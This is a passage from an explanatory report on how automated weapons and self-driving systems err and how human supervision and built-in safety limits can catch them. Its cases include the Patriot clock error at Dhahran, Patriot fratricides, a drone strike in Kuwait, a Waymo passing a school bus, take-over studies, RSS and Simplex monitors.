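No official finding on the cause appears to be public. In October 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three jets only as losses to friendly fire.

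If the press accounts are right, a pilot mistook three allied jets for enemies in daylight, and no automatic weapon chose the targets. That would mean removing automation does not reliably prevent fratricide. A former US Air Force pilot quoted by ThePrint found the reported mistake puzzling, because an F-15E is hard to confuse with an Iranian aircraft.

Automation seems to have mattered most in the Tornado case, where the crew had little to go on besides a software label. On the Vincennes, people introduced the error. A handful of accidents cannot show whether people or software make more mistakes, because that would require knowing how often each correctly held fire, and armed forces rarely publish such figures.

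### A third of a second at Dhahran

Failing to fire can also kill people. A little over a year before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Stark's Phalanx gun was in standby and never fired. Afterwards, the Navy changed its rules to make it clearer that captains need not wait for an attacker to fire first.

The best-documented miss happened on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, when an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery covering the area did not launch an interceptor because of a software error. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), explained the error in *Patriot Missile Defense: Software Problem Led to System Failure at Dhahran* (1992).

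When Patriot's radar detected an object, the software predicted where it would be a moment later if it was a Scud. The system then looked for the object only within a small window, called the range gate, around that position. If the object was there, the software confirmed it as a Scud; otherwise, it discarded the first detection as a false alarm. This check was meant to prevent needless launches, but it depended on the range gate being in the right place.

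To predict the position, the software needed the time. Its clock counted tenths of a second since the battery was switched on, and the software multiplied that count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits:

0.1 = 0.000110011001100… (in binary)

Patriot's computer stored numbers in 24 bits and cut off the rest, which made its value for 0.1 too small by about 0.000000095. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the total error was

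3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO calculated how far the window would shift for a Scud as the running time increased:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Army knew from Israeli data that eight hours of running shifted the window by 20% of its length. The table gives that shift as 55 metres, so the window was about 275 metres long. After 20 hours, the window had moved by half its length, and a Scud that should have been at its centre was at the edge. At Dhahran, it had moved by two and a half times its length, so the software found nothing where it searched and dropped the track.

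The software needed only the time between two radar readings, so if both readings came from the same slow clock, nearly all of the error should have cancelled. Over one second, the clock would be wrong by about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about 2 millimetres. Robert Skeel, a specialist in numerical computing, explained why the error did not cancel in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992). Programmers had made the system worse by introducing a more accurate time conversion in some parts of the software but not in others. The software then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result.

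The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, but assumed that its own batteries did not run for as long without a break. Its engineers finished the corrected software by 16 February. On 21 February, the project office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock within about a minute and a half, but nobody had told the crew at Dhahran that they needed to do it. The corrected software reached them on 26 February, the day after the attack.

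Even with correct tracking, an interceptor could have missed, and the 28 soldiers might still have died. Later in 1992, GAO found strong evidence that Patriot had destroyed the warhead in only about 9% of its engagements in that war. Many people believed at the time that it had done far better. Hawley writes that Patriot's "seeming success" against Scuds encouraged the unquestioning trust in its software that contributed to the fratricides of 2003.

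### The drone that no radar detected

At Dhahran, the radar detected the missile but the software discarded it. At Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, the defences did not detect the Iranian drone that struck on 1 March 2026, the second day of the war with Iran. It killed six American soldiers and wounded more than 30.

The Army's findings became public in December 2026, when the Associated Press obtained a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages. According to the agency's story, published in The Straits Times as *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), no radar "or other defensive measures" detected the drone, and no alarm sounded. The soldiers had sheltered in bunkers since 7 a.m. At 9:38 the loudspeakers announced an all-clear, and the soldiers took off their helmets and went back to work. About 20 minutes later the drone came through the roof of the command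 post.

Without a detection, there was no track for the software to classify and no shot for an operator to approve, so a more sensitive firing threshold would have made no difference. As with Tesla's dazzled cameras, people could also mistake the lack of a detection for a lack of danger. The published account does not explain who decided on the all-clear or what they relied on.

How the drone escaped detection is not public either. News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, describes a jet-powered Shahed that dived vertically onto the building. Some radars cannot see directly overhead, so a steep dive might hide a drone in its last seconds, but the dive can hardly be the whole explanation because the drone first had to fly towards the port. Military briefers told the families that the drone used new technology, "undetectable"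 at the time. Outsiders cannot check that claim, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian drone evaded US detection systems in deadly attack in Kuwait* reports that the Army will not share the technical details.

Soldiers who were there blame the preparations as well. The Army had moved their operations centre from a nearby base to the port to spread out possible targets, and it thought a commercial harbour was less likely to be attacked. One soldier told investigators there was "no air defence that I was aware of" at the port. The Army replies that all American installations in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones. Both statements could be true if those defences were elsewhere. The Associated Press had earlier reported that the port's only American air-defence support was a Patriot system, poorly suited to shooting down drones, near the base the soldiers had left.

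The Army concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties, and the unredacted parts of its report recommend no discipline. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the inquiry was meant to establish the facts, not to look for wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. The lack of recommended discipline is therefore weak evidence that commanders prepared well. A wounded officer, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked for an outside investigation.

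A News also relays a report in The Atlantic that Pentagon leaders had repeatedly rejected advice to send Ukrainian interceptor drones to bases in the Middle East. Those interceptors have worked against other Shaheds, but they probably would not have stopped this one without better sensors, because they too need the target to be detected first.

The F-15Es went down over Kuwait about 21 hours after the strike on the port. Nobody has shown that the strike played a part in their loss. But people who have just seen an attack get through have an understandable reason to fire sooner the next time, as the Navy's change of rules after the attack on the Stark also suggests.

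### What is known about AI-based systems

None of the published explanations of these accidents involves machine learning. Patriot's errors came from fixed rules and arithmetic, and the published findings on the Gettysburg concern IFF, data links, software faults and people. For 2025 and 2026, no government appears to have published an investigation that traces a mistaken shot by a counter-drone or air-defence system to a learned classifier.

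This is little evidence of how often such mistakes happen. Armed forces investigate themselves and decide what to release. More than 50 pages of the Port Shuaiba report, for example, are completely blank. Many errors would also leave no victim to prompt an inquiry. If a counter-drone system jams a harmless hobby drone or fires at a bird, the crew may never learn what it was, or may record the event as a success.

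The best-known public error rate is for Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants for possible attack. In April 2024, intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972 that the army knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account and said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists. Even if the figure is right, it cannot be applied to a system that looks for drones, which has different sensors, different targets and much less time.

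To establish that a learned classifier caused a mistaken shot, investigators would need the recorded sensor data, the classifier's label and confidence score, the firing threshold and a record of what the operator saw. The NTSB published much of the equivalent data about the Uber crash in Tempe, including how the pedestrian's label changed from moment to moment. No comparable public record exists for an AI-based weapon. Even with complete data, the cause might be harder to find than it was at Dhahran, where GAO could point to one badly stored number. A learned classifier's errors may come from millions of numbers that no engineer chose individually.

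## Can a human supervisor stop the mistake in time?

After an American Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in March 2003, commanders wanted a second look at any target before firing, so they told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone changed its status to ready.

In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from their battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and he either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor destroyed a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

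### How the safeguard became the trigger

The effect of the order depended on which of Patriot's two modes the batteries were using:

| Launcher status | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |
| Ready | Fires only if an operator authorises it | Fires unless an operator halts it |

In automatic mode, only the standby setting kept the missiles from launching. The setting was meant for preparing the launchers, but commanders also relied on it to keep a human decision in the process. The director's order to prepare the launchers removed that safeguard. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode beforehand would have made his order harmless, because someone would still have had to authorise the launch, but it would also have slowed their response to a real missile.

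An operator could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board of inquiry decided there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended reprimanding the director. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and calls the board's reasoning hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18, because they had fired at what the system had identified as a missile.

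### One minute of panic

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the Army's air defence centre, asked for help keeping Patriot crews vigilant during work he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley, whose laboratory took on the problem, says that people are very poor at this kind of work. Watching a screen where nothing unusual happens is tiring, and a long run of correct results makes further checks seem unnecessary. When something does go wrong, operators who have only been watching must first work out what is happening, so they react more slowly than those who have been in control throughout.

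Hawley argues that the Army trusted Patriot naively, prepared its crews badly and never accepted that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating a manual one. The design made supervision harder because automatic mode had few "decision leverage points", his term for places where an operator can influence how the software conducts an engagement. The operator could do little except let it run or stop it.

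The Army's habits added to the problem. Hawley's 2007 study quotes a description of the culture around Patriot: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. He argues that under these conditions a weapon is in effect fully automatic even with a crew at the controls. Military rules called for "positive human control" but never clearly defined it, and in his experience officials considered the rule met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

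Hawley had warned the Army about these risks in 1992, so he has some stake in this explanation. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion separately. It recommended giving operators more control over engagements and training them on confusing scenarios that include events they haven't been briefed on.

The problem has been hard to correct. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software together with a larger command post, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough to run an engagement. Simulated fratricides were still far too common, and the test unit's training had fallen short of its goals. By 2017, crews were learning how to question the system's labels, but their courses were not much longer and they still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Similar errors kept appearing in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

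### A wrong answer with time to spare

Human supervision can fail for reasons other than lack of time. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one such case. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but no crash occurred.

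The car had behaved correctly until it received the answer. It had already stopped, and waiting longer would only have delayed an empty vehicle. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause or explained why the agent answered as they did. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered out of habit.

Whatever the reason, the car treated one person's answer as enough to proceed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car's software was 90% sure that the signals were active, and that agents give the wrong answer 5% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

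(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

That chance is far too high to justify driving past. If a second agent also says "No", and the two agents' errors are independent, the chance falls to about 2%. It falls much less if both are looking at the same poor image. A safer design would let one agent's answer make the car more cautious but require stronger evidence before making it less cautious.

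This happened after Waymo released a software update in November 2025 to stop its cars passing school buses. An update that helps the car recognise a bus does not prevent an agent from overruling the car. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA's later review of the recall covers 2,895 vehicles. If the review examines only the software in those vehicles, it could miss mistakes by agents.

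Five human drivers also passed the bus on that street, including one who had been waiting behind the Waymo. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo claims to perform better than human drivers around school buses and says human drivers commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year in Austin. That total doesn't show whether Waymo performs better, because human drivers also encounter far more school buses.

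### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have measured how quickly people can take over from an automated car, usually in a driving simulator. The car drives itself, sometimes while the participant reads or uses a phone. Then an alert sounds or a hazard appears, and the researchers record the time until the participant brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average take-over times from 129 such studies.

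The averages ranged from 0.87 seconds, when participants had to brake for a bright red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when they had a 60-second countdown. An earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found a mean of about 3 seconds. It also found that people take longer when they have longer:

| Time allowed (seconds) | Average take-over time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 |
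| 4 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 2.69 |
| 7 | 3.04 |

A slow response in an experiment may mean only that the driver saw no need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over from the automation faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once, and when the alert used sound or vibration. Holding a device or looking at another task slowed them down. Age had no consistent effect.

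These averages make supervision look easier than it is. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that collisions come from the slowest responses, and that participants knew they were in an experiment. If take-over times averaged 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and the long tail typical of reaction times (a lognormal distribution), about 9% of drivers would need more than 5 seconds and about 2% more than 7. A manufacturer that allowed only the average time would leave a large share of drivers too little time to take over.

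The researchers also measured how quickly drivers acted, which is different from how well they acted. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links faster take-overs to harsher braking and steering, less stable lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Some drivers may have reacted before they understood the situation. But dangerous situations also require fast reactions and harsh manoeuvres, so the correlation does not show that acting quickly caused the crashes.

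The same review found that take-over times were 64.7% shorter with an alert. At face value, this means a driver who needs 3 seconds with an alert would need about 8.5 without one. This is a serious problem for supervision because a system that has misjudged a hazard usually gives no alert. In the 51-study review, urgent requests were associated with take-over times 36.7% longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgency shortened them. The two reviews may have defined urgency differently.

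How far ahead a car must warn its driver depends on how long the driver needs to take over. At 40 mph, a car travels 54 metres during a 3-second take-over and needs another 23 metres to stop under hard braking, so the alert must come at least 77 metres before the obstacle. Reviewers have judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and about 10 seconds adequate. At the same speed, a 7-second take-over requires a warning 148 metres ahead, and a 10-second one requires 202 metres.

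### When people follow bad advice

A supervisor who reacts in time can still make the wrong decision. They may rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, which is called automation bias, or reject its advice despite evidence that it is reliable, which is called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. In each of ten further rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft with some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively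 tested or still being tested.

People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

The advice was sometimes correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The experiment shows who is easily persuaded, but the switching rates do not measure how often people defer to a machine when they should not.

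A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), comes closer to measuring that. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task, and the study compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all these rounds, including those where the advice was correct, and the public did so in 9.0%. In only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public, according to the study's statistical model.

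Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training, including training with AI, may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets also got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52%, but the model adjusts for this. Either explanation is more encouraging than the Patriot record. Still, the cadets were students taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and their mistakes could not kill anyone.

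The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably exaggerates their distrust, because the study seems to have included rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and the AI agreed. Keeping the answer in such a round does not show distrust of the AI. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there should be about 519 rounds with advice, and the study analysed 516.

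The experiment also could not test whether people notice a danger when the machine reports nothing, as with the drone at Port Shuaiba. Reliable machines may make this kind of supervision worse, because an operator who has seen many correct labels has little reason to suspect the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

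### Time available and time needed

The time a supervisor has differs enormously between cases:

| Decision | Time available to a person |
|---|---|
| Braking for a stationary lorry 30 metres ahead at 40 mph | 0.4 seconds |
| Braking in Tempe, if the car had alerted its operator on first detecting the pedestrian | About 4 seconds |
| Deciding whether the Tornado was a missile | Less than 10 seconds, or about a minute |
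| Firing at a missile 90 seconds from landing, with an interceptor that needs 30 seconds | Up to 60 seconds |
| Deciding whether to pass the school bus in Austin | Until the bus put its stop arms away |

No supervisor could help in the lorry case. In Tempe, four seconds' warning would probably have been enough for an attentive operator, but one watching a television show might not have reacted in time. The car gave no warning because its software had not recognised that it was heading for a collision.

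Hawley's 2007 study puts the decision time for the Tornado at less than 10 seconds, while Britain's Ministry of Defence puts it at about a minute. The figures may start from different moments. A minute might allow a radio call to ask whether friendly jets are returning, but 10 seconds would barely allow the crew to read the screen and repeat an IFF check.

Drivers' take-over times are a poor guide to how long a battery crew needs, because a driver can often see the obstacle, while the crew may have to find out from someone else whose aircraft they are tracking. Stopping a mistake that has already begun can take even longer, as it did on the Gettysburg, where the order to hold fire took almost five minutes.

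### When human approval is worth having

The best argument for human approval is that people can use information the software lacks, such as the return routes of friendly jets. They can also handle situations its designers didn't expect. Approval also makes someone responsible for the decision, which gives that person a reason to question the software's recommendation.

Responsibility is a weaker argument for human supervision when the supervisor has no real chance to prevent the mistake. Punishing an operator for failing to act within ten seconds may satisfy a board of inquiry, but it doesn't give the next operator more time, and it can leave a confusing control in place.

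Requiring human approval can also block correct actions. In the earlier illustration with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, the software raised about 4 false alarms. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the false alarms but also wrongly rejects 10% of the real missiles. Review then prevents about 3.7 mistaken shots and lets 0.9 missiles through. This is worthwhile if the two errors are equally bad, but if a missed missile is ten times as bad as a mistaken shot, review does more harm than good, because the missed missiles are then equivalent to 9 mistaken shots. If the software instead raised 41 false alarms, review would prevent about 37 mistaken shots and be worthwhile even at that ratio.

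These figures assume that the reviewer has more to go on than the software's label.

The same reasoning determines what the machine should do if the person does not answer in time. A late answer causes a miss if the machine needs approval to fire and the threat is real, and a false alarm if the machine fires unless someone objects and the threat is not real. The machine should therefore fire by default only when the threat is likely enough to meet the firing threshold described earlier. A battery should usually wait for approval on a day with thousands of friendly flights and few missiles, but during a mass missile attack it should usually fire unless someone stops it.

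Crews also need to know whether a weapon will fire if they do nothing. In April 2003, the batteries were on standby and would hold fire unless someone acted. The director did not realise that, after his order, they would fire unless someone stopped them.

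## What limits can be built into a vehicle's collision avoidance?

When a car has less than half a second left to brake, no supervisor can correct its software, so any limits must be built in beforehand. Engineers can give the car rules that keep it out of such situations, and add a simpler program that takes over when the main one is about to break those rules. Researchers have tried this on learned driving software mostly in simulation, but airliners and fighter jets have had comparable protection for years.

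### A provably safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules with a mathematical proof that a car obeying them will not cause a collision if certain assumptions hold. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The simplest rule concerns the distance to the car in front.

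If the front car, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max, it travels v_f²/2b_max before it stops. The rear car, at speed v_r, takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it spends that time accelerating at rate a. It covers v_r × ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes at b_min, the lowest braking rate it is guaranteed to apply, and travels another (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min.

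RSS assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the front car is the slower of the two, it therefore stays slower, and the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped. To avoid a collision, the gap at the start must be at least the difference between the two stopping distances:

d = v_r × ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero, because the front car will stop farther ahead than the rear car can reach.

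Take two cars at 30 m/s (67 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s²:

d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 metres

If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term falls to 80.1 and the distance falls from 79 metres to 39. Most of the 79 metres comes from the assumed difference in braking. Halving the response time would save less than 12 metres.

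| Hardest braking by the front car (m/s²) | Least braking by the rear car (m/s²) | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 39 m |
| 10 | 6 | 50 m |
| 8 | 4 | 79 m |
| No limit (the front car stops dead) | 6 | 95 m |
| No limit (the front car stops dead) | 4 | 135 m |

While the gap is at least d, the car may drive without restriction. When the gap becomes too short, the car must make the "proper response" defined in RSS. It must start braking at b_min or harder within ρ seconds, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

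The proof works by induction. The car starts with a safe gap. When the gap stops being safe, it is still just long enough for the car to complete a proper response without contact. The response ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, and the same argument applies to whatever happens next. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as more a way of breaking safety down into conditions that engineers can check than a method of driving.

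The proof holds only if the front car never reverses or brakes harder than b_max, the rear car responds in time and brakes at least as hard as b_min, and the gap and both speeds are measured correctly. If the rear car leaves 39 metres, based on a b_max of 8 m/s², and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 26 mph. On ice, the rear car might not be able to brake as hard as b_min.

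RSS sets similar minimum distances for oncoming cars and for cars side by side. It also requires a car to respect right of way, take care where it cannot see, and avoid a collision whenever it can do so without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a multi-lane road obeyed the distance rules, there would be no collisions.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the numbers. So far, the engineering association IEEE has done part of this work through an industry standard, IEEE 2846. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider when they build models such as RSS. A companion document, IEEE 3321, offers methods for choosing the values, with the caution that following it "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system."

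IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces an amendment to IEEE 2846 that covers more scenarios and more kinds of road user. The group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, and US regulators occasionally attend as observers. The firms that build the cars therefore have a lot of influence over which behaviour counts as foreseeable.

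### Staying where a crash is still avoidable

Because other road users can do more than brake, reachability analysis computes every position that a road user could reach at each future moment, given limits on speed and acceleration. The car's plan is safe if it never puts the car where another road user could be at that moment.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing 3 metres from a car's path and can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction. After one second she could be up to 2 metres from where she started, which is still outside the path, but after two seconds she could have moved 4 metres and be in it. The car can therefore continue if it will pass her within a second, but if it needs two seconds, it must be able to stop in case she moves into its path.

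The same method can account for people the car cannot see. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a planner that looks, at each step, for a plan that makes progress if hidden areas are empty. The plan must also leave a safe fallback if they are not, whatever the other road users do. If the planner finds no such plan, it follows the fallback from the previous step. The car therefore always has a safe plan, as long as it started with one and the computed positions include everywhere other road users could be.

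Collision avoidance can limit a car's speed before anyone appears. If a child could step out 8 metres ahead, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay must be going no faster than about 21 mph to stop in time. At 5 metres, the limit is about 16 mph.

In practice, the planner considers only movements that traffic rules allow. Without some such restriction, it would have to account for an oncoming lorry swerving across the road at any moment, and no plan would count as safe. But the positions it computes could then exclude those of a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk, as in Tempe, and the safety guarantee would not cover that pedestrian.

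Safety checks must also sacrifice some precision for speed. According to *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025), precise reachability analysis is too slow to run on a moving car in complex surroundings. Faster methods use conservative approximations, so they often overestimate the danger and make the car drive too cautiously.

A control barrier function expresses the remaining safety margin as a single number and limits how quickly the car may use it up. For a car approaching the stationary lorry of the earlier example, the margin is the spare distance

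h = D − v²/2b

where D is the distance to the lorry, v the car's speed and b its hardest braking. While h is zero or more, the car can still stop in time. The filter permits only those commands that keep

rate of change of h ≥ −λh

so the car may use up a large margin quickly but a small one only slowly. Here the condition works out as a limit on the acceleration u:

u ≤ b(λh/v − 1)

The table applies this to a car at 40 mph that can brake at 7 m/s² and has no delay in its brakes:

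| Distance to the lorry | Spare distance h | Limit with λ = 1 per second | Limit with λ = 3 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 27 m | Accelerate at up to 3.6 m/s² | No practical limit |
| 40 m | 17 m | Brake at 0.3 m/s² or harder | No practical limit |
| 30 m | 7 m | Brake at 4.2 m/s² or harder | Accelerate at up to 1.3 m/s² |
| 25 m | 2 m | Brake at 6.2 m/s² or harder | Brake at 4.5 m/s² or harder |
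| 22.9 m | 0 m | Brake at 7 m/s² | Brake at 7 m/s² |

Both settings keep the car from hitting the lorry. With λ = 1, the filter intervenes early and gently, so it also intervenes in many situations that would have resolved without it. With λ = 3, it waits longer before overriding the planner and then brakes abruptly.

The formula treats time as continuous, but a car's computer issues commands in steps. A filter that checks only one step ahead can allow a command after which no safe command remains. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) tested this on simulated roundabouts and intersections, using learned driving policies that were unsafe without a filter. With a one-step condition, the cars collided even when the filter used their exact outlines. There were no collisions, even with approximate outlines, when the condition was designed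 so that a permitted next command always exists.

### A simple checker for a complex planner

A modern driving planner may be a neural network with millions of parameters, and nobody can prove that it will always choose a safe path. A program that brakes in a straight line is much easier to prove correct. A runtime monitor leaves the planner in control until the vehicle is about to break a safety limit, then switches control to the braking program.

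The usual arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it as a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. The switching rule has to suit the particular system, so each developer must design one.

In the lorry example, a minimal rule could have the monitor check ten times a second whether the car could still stop in time if it followed the planner's command for another 0.1 seconds and then braked fully. At 40 mph, with brakes that take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car needs 26.5 metres to stop. With 30 metres left, another 0.1 seconds would leave 28.2 metres, so the monitor lets the planner continue. At 28.2 metres, another 0.1 seconds would leave only 26.4, so the monitor rejects the command and brakes, and the car stops with 1.7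 metres to spare.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the planner. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lets it do so once the vehicle is safe and stable. If the monitor returned control as soon as the margin was barely positive, the planner might repeat the same command, and the car would alternate between braking and accelerating.

The fallback has to suit the situation in which the monitor uses it, as the Cruise crash showed. According to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), developers must also check whether the planner and the fallback share sensors, power, processors or memory, because one fault could then disable both. They must make sure that the monitor detects the hazard early enough for the fallback to work, and that the planner and the fallback are compatible, unlike Uber's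 system and the Volvo's built-in emergency braking in Tempe.

### Filters around learned driving models

Instead of adding a filter, developers can train the planner on more dangerous situations. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) did this for two learned planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. The researchers generated 50 scenes for each planner, with other traffic chosen to make that planner crash, and paired each scene with a safe escape route to learn from. In a separate simulated test of dangerous scenes, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%.

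That is a large improvement for 50 scenes, and the retraining largely preserved normal driving. But one retrained planner still crashed in about one in eight test scenes, and the other in about one in five. These scenes are dangerous by design, so the rates do not apply to ordinary driving. The training also transferred poorly. When DiffusionDrive learned from SparseDrive's scenes instead of its own, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 percentage points instead of 18.3. Developers may therefore need to search for a planner's weaknesses again each time it changes.

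Filters have prevented collisions more completely, though in easier tests. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) added a barrier-function filter to a deliberately undertrained policy whose car kept hitting the edges of the road. In four simulated traffic scenarios, the policy averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions without the filter and none with it. The researchers ran each scenario five times for 30 seconds each, so the result covers only ten minutes of driving.

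*SanDRA* (2025) applies the same idea to a large language model. The model proposes an action, and reachability analysis checks whether the car can take it safely and within the traffic rules. The system always keeps a fail-safe plan that ends in a state the car can hold indefinitely, such as following another vehicle under a cruise controller that has its own safety proof.

A simulator can make such a fallback look better than it would be on the road. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) puts a Simplex monitor around a model that turns camera images and text into driving commands. Its fallback is a rule-based driver built into the simulator, which receives the true position of every other road user. A real car's fallback has to work from sensors, possibly the same ones that caused the planner's error. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tested its safety layer with injected faults, but on simulated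 roads without traffic, in daylight and clear weather. Unlike a plain override, this safety layer also sends the planner the locations of obstacles it has found, so the planner can choose a new route instead of repeatedly driving at something it has missed.

Most filters check only for immediate dangers such as collisions and leaving the road, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. Waymo's cars drove into closed construction lanes that looked empty, and such a filter would probably not have stopped them. It would also need data on which areas are closed.

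### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

For decades, large airliners have carried a last-resort system that can contradict whoever is in charge. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on both aircraft, gave the passenger jet's crew an instruction to climb and the cargo crew an instruction to descend. The air traffic controller told the passenger jet's crew to descend, and they obeyed him, while the cargo crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

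According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and compares a standard climb with a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical space between the aircraft, then the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough. To coordinate, the system on one aircraft chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb".

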